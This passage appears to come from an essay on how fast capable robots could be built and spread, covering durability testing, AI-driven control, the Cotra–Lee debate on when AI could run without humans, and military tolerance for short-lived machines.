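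Better hands require new sensors and muscles, and according to the essay, AI will probably help a lot with designing them. But a simulation is a poor substitute for a month of hard use, because it may leave out the kind of damage that matters. Building and testing prototypes becomes the slowest step once AI has sped up the design work.

A good reply, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. The reader also recalls that such robots were tidying messy rooms years ago. A truly capable AI should control a robot at least as well as a person can. Suppose skilled operators can complete 80 of 100 warehouse tasks with a certain robot, while its own software completes 30. Better AI could then let the robot complete another 50 tasks without any new parts.

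Skilled control can also make up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Smoother movements might save energy and reduce wear. But doing a task once by remote control doesn't show that the robot's elbow will survive 10,000 repetitions.

Durability is central to *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and suspects that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He points to the difficulty of matching the human hand, and to the gap between a million-dollar prototype that needs repairs after a few days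 and a body that works for decades. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

Lee also expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype that matches a person and a fleet of 100 million or more. Growing from 1,000 good robots to 100 million takes almost 17 doublings, so his timeline implies one doubling every 7 to 14 months, about as fast as the first doubling in Forethought's estimate. The two sides disagree less about how quickly good robots could multiply at first than about how long it will take to build the first one.

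### Machines that only have to last a week

Armies and police forces may accept robots that wear out quickly, cost a lot or have passed few tests, so civilian qualification times aren't a firm lower bound for them. A battery that survives only 20 charges is useless in a warehouse but could be enough for a machine that an army expects to lose within weeks, provided it delivers enough power. Lee makes a similar point about small fleets, which could use robots that break down once a week if someone kept repairing or replacing them. Simple machines can spread fast under such conditions. During the war in Ukraine, production of small piloted attack drones grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, according to Denain and Rivière. Police have less freedom than armies because a robot that falls over or catches fire in a street may injure the people it is there to protect.

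Lower standards don't remove the limits on production and repair. To keep 10,000 humanoids in service when each lasts a week, a state would need 520,000 replacements or major repairs a year. If all of these were new robots, that would be more than 30 times the world's output in 2025 and slightly more than today's gearbox supply allows. If each robot lasted three months, the state would need 40,000 a year. If each robot spent a week in the workshop for every week of work, the state would have to own 20,000 to keep 10,000 working, and would also need mechanics and spare parts.
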